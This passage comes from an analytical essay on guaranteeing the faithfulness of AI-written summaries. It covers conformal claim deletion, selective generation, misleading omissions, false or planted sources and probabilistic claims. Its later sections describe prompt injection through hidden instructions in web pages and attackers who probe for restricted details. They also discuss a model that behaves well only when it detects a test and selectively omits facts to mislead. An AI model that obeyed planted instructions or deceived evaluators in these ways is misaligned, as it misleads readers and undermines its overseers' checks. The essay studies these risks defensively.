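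For a permitted failure rate α, the threshold is

$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } r_1, \dots, r_n$$

With 99 summaries and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest value. When the model summarizes a new source D, the program deletes every claim with a score of q̂ or below. If S′ is what remains, then

$$P(D \models s \text{ for every claim } s \text{ in } S') \ge 1-\alpha$$

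The proof assumes that the new summary is of the same kind as the 99 others. Its r is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than q̂. If it is no higher, the program deletes all the unsupported claims.

The guarantee covers the whole summary, so it doesn't shrink as summaries get longer. It also holds however bad the scores are, which is surprising until one notices that an empty summary counts as faithful. Bad scores just make the program delete more. Suppose that 73% of a model's five-claim summaries are faithful and the other 27% each contain exactly one unsupported claim. With many calibration examples, the program would delete about these shares of all claims:

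| Target for faithful summaries | Deleted with perfect scores | Deleted with random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4% | 26% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 63% |
| 95% | 4.4% | 81% |
| 99% | 5.2% | 96% |

Real scores fall in between. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that they could guarantee correctness rates of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output. For the ibuprofen summary scored with single sentence pairs, a threshold of 0.5 would delete the invented claim about randomization but also the correct 55% claim, leaving only the sentence about funding.

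The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case could have come at any position among the calibration cases. A developer breaks this assumption by calibrating on news articles and then summarizing contracts, or by updating the summarizing model without collecting new labels.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all kinds of sources. If four-fifths of the sources are news articles, the rest are contracts, and 98% of the news summaries are faithful, the developer could meet the target with only 58% of contract summaries faithful, since 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90. A lawyer who used the tool only for contracts would get faithful summaries much less often than advertised. The developer can fix this by calibrating on contracts separately, which takes more labelling.

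The labels also limit the guarantee. It covers only claims that the annotators would have marked as unsupported, so subtle additions that they miss may remain in the summary. If a model then rewrites the surviving claims as smooth prose, it can introduce errors that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Withholding the whole summary

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, let a model decline to answer instead of deleting parts of its answer. They also used entailment as the test of correctness, which lets an answer count as right even when its wording differs from the reference. Their method learns a rule for when to answer. If ε is the permitted error rate among the answers given and δ the permitted chance that calibration goes wrong, the guarantee is

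$$P\big(\Pr[\text{answer fails the entailment test} \mid \text{model answers}] \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The outer probability is over the random draw of the calibration sample. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee averages over that draw, so with 99 calibration summaries and a 90% target, one developer's actual rate could easily be 87% and another's 93%. Lee and colleagues' version lets a developer promise, with confidence 1 − δ, that the rate for their particular system is acceptable. It assumes that the calibration examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

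One version of the method needs human entailment labels for all its calibration examples. Another saves labour by having a learned classifier label additional examples, and accounts for the classifier's possible mistakes in the calculation.

Withholding whole outputs can discard a lot of good text. In the earlier example of five-sentence summaries, 6% of sentences are unsupported and GPT-5 flags 9.9%. If errors and flags are independent across sentences, withholding every summary with a flag would remove about 41% of them (1 − 0.901⁵), and about 91% of the rest would be faithful. Deleting only the flagged sentences would also make about 91% of summaries faithful, but would remove only about a tenth of the text. A developer with a perfect selector would need to withhold 19% of summaries for 90% of the rest to be faithful.

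Withholding a summary still has one advantage over deleting sentences from it, because a reader who gets no summary knows to open the source. If the only sentence about nausea is deleted, the reader doesn't know that anything is missing.

Neither guarantee would work for a safety boundary like OpenAI's. Someone trying to extract restricted details chooses inputs likely to make the model fail, so those inputs won't resemble the calibration sample. The rate could be 99% for ordinary users and close to zero for a determined attacker.

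### Entailed but misleading

Suppose a model summarizes the ibuprofen source like this: "Pain scores fell in 66 of 120 adults who took ibuprofen for eight weeks. Two stopped early because of nausea." The source entails both sentences. But the summary omits that the tablet maker paid for the study, and many readers will assume the study was independent.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained this kind of inference in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes being truthful, relevant and as informative as the conversation needs. They then infer whatever would make the speaker's words cooperative, and Grice called these inferences conversational implicatures. In his example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that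 the student is bad at philosophy, though the teacher never wrote that.

A reader of the ibuprofen summary can reason in the same way. The summarizer had the whole report. Who paid for a drug trial matters to anyone judging it, and takes only a few words to mention. A cooperative writer would have mentioned a financial interest, so the reader can conclude that there probably wasn't one. That belief is false, but it comes from an omission, so a checker that tests each claim in the summary will never find it.

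The reader-based definition of entailment counts the source's implicatures as part of its content, so "Most of the passengers survived" entails that some died. Under this definition, nobody checks the summary's implicatures against the source, even though they affect readers just as much.

One reply is to check them too. If I(S) is everything that a typical reader would conclude from summary S, the rule could require

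$$D \cup K \models i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } I(S)$$

Requiring a summary to follow from its input is right in principle, but the requirement is hard to apply because readers can draw conclusions from anything the summary leaves out. A checker would have to consider every omitted fact that might have mattered.

A more practical reply is to require certain content for each kind of document. A developer could make every summary of a drug trial state who paid, how many people took part, and what harms the report mentions. A program could then detect some dangerous omissions. This works for trial reports, which resemble one another, but less well for news or letters. Another option is to have one group read the source and another read the summary, then ask both questions such as "Did the study's funder have a stake in the result?" If their answers differ, the summary has misled people,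 even if the entailment checker approved it. This test costs too much to run on every summary, but developers could use it to compare summarizers.

Evans and colleagues suggest that people could ask a truthful system whether they would feel misled if they knew more. A summarizer can answer a narrower question from the source alone, such as "What in the report would make me trust this result less?", but only if readers think to ask it.

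### False and planted sources

A faithful summary also carries over any errors in its source, which is one reason to let a model add marked corrections. The usual defence of strict faithfulness is that it makes the summarizer responsible for matching the source and whoever chose the source responsible for its accuracy. That division is reasonable when a lawyer asks for a summary of a witness statement, but less so when a search engine summarizes pages that its users didn't choose and may never look at.

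The rule also lets an attacker who can write the source control the summary. A company could publish a page claiming that its tablets cured every patient, and a faithful summary would report the claim. The rule gives some protection against hidden instructions in a page, such as an order to recommend the tablets. OpenAI gives quoted text and web search results no authority over its models by default, so a model should treat such an order as part of the page's content. If the model obeys it anyway, a checker could flag the recommendation as unsupported. But an attacker can avoid this by recommending the tablets in plain sentences on the page, which the summary can then faithfully repeat.

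### Claims that are likely separately but not together

In strict logic, a source that implies each of two claims also implies both together, but this doesn't hold when "follows from" is defined by likelihood. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on each of the next seven days. For any one day, the claim that it will rain is most likely true, but if the days are independent, the chance of rain on all seven is 48% (0.9⁷). A checker that accepts any claim that is most likely true would approve all seven claims, even though the summary they form is probably false.

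The problem can occur in any summary that states possibilities as facts. For a ten-claim summary to have at least a 95% chance of being entirely true, however its claims are related, each claim would need about a 99.5% chance of being true.

A conformal guarantee doesn't solve this. It ensures that every remaining claim would probably pass the annotators' test, but if that test is "most likely true", all seven rain sentences pass. A better remedy is Korman and colleagues' requirement that the reader be justified in inferring the claim itself. The forecast justifies "There is a 90% chance of rain on Monday" but not "It will rain on Monday", and a summary can state all seven chances without becoming less likely to be true. Summarizers should keep the source's "probably" and "may", and annotators should judge the summary as a whole as well as each claim.

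### What compliance shows about a model's aims

A model that summarizes faithfully may do so because training gave it a general concern for accuracy, because training rewarded copying, or because it behaves well when it detects a test. All three would produce the same summaries in an evaluation. OpenAI says one reason its models don't fully match its Model Spec is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

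Faithful summaries are particularly weak evidence about a model's aims because a model with bad aims would usually have no reason to write unfaithful ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, and that a model passes a faithfulness test 97% of the time if it does and 99% if it doesn't. A pass should lower the estimate only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.97}{0.1 \times 0.97 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 9.8\%$$

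More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much if the model behaves the same way in all of them. Tests where unfaithfulness would benefit the model should be more informative. For example, an evaluator could ask the model to summarize a report that recommends shutting it down.

One reply is that the rule is meant to limit what a model can do to its readers, whatever its aims are, not to reveal those aims. Counting the till every evening limits what a dishonest cashier can take in the same way. If a program checks each summary against its source, a model can spread a false story only by getting it past the checker.

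Requiring every claim to follow from the source limits what a model can write, but it still allows very different summaries. A model that could only copy five sentences from a 100-sentence report, in their original order, could still produce about 75 million summaries. Every sentence would pass a check against the report, yet some of the summaries would leave out every risk the report mentions. A developer worried about a model's aims would therefore need to check which facts it tends to omit across many summaries, for example whether it leaves out manufacturer funding more often when the result favours a particular company.
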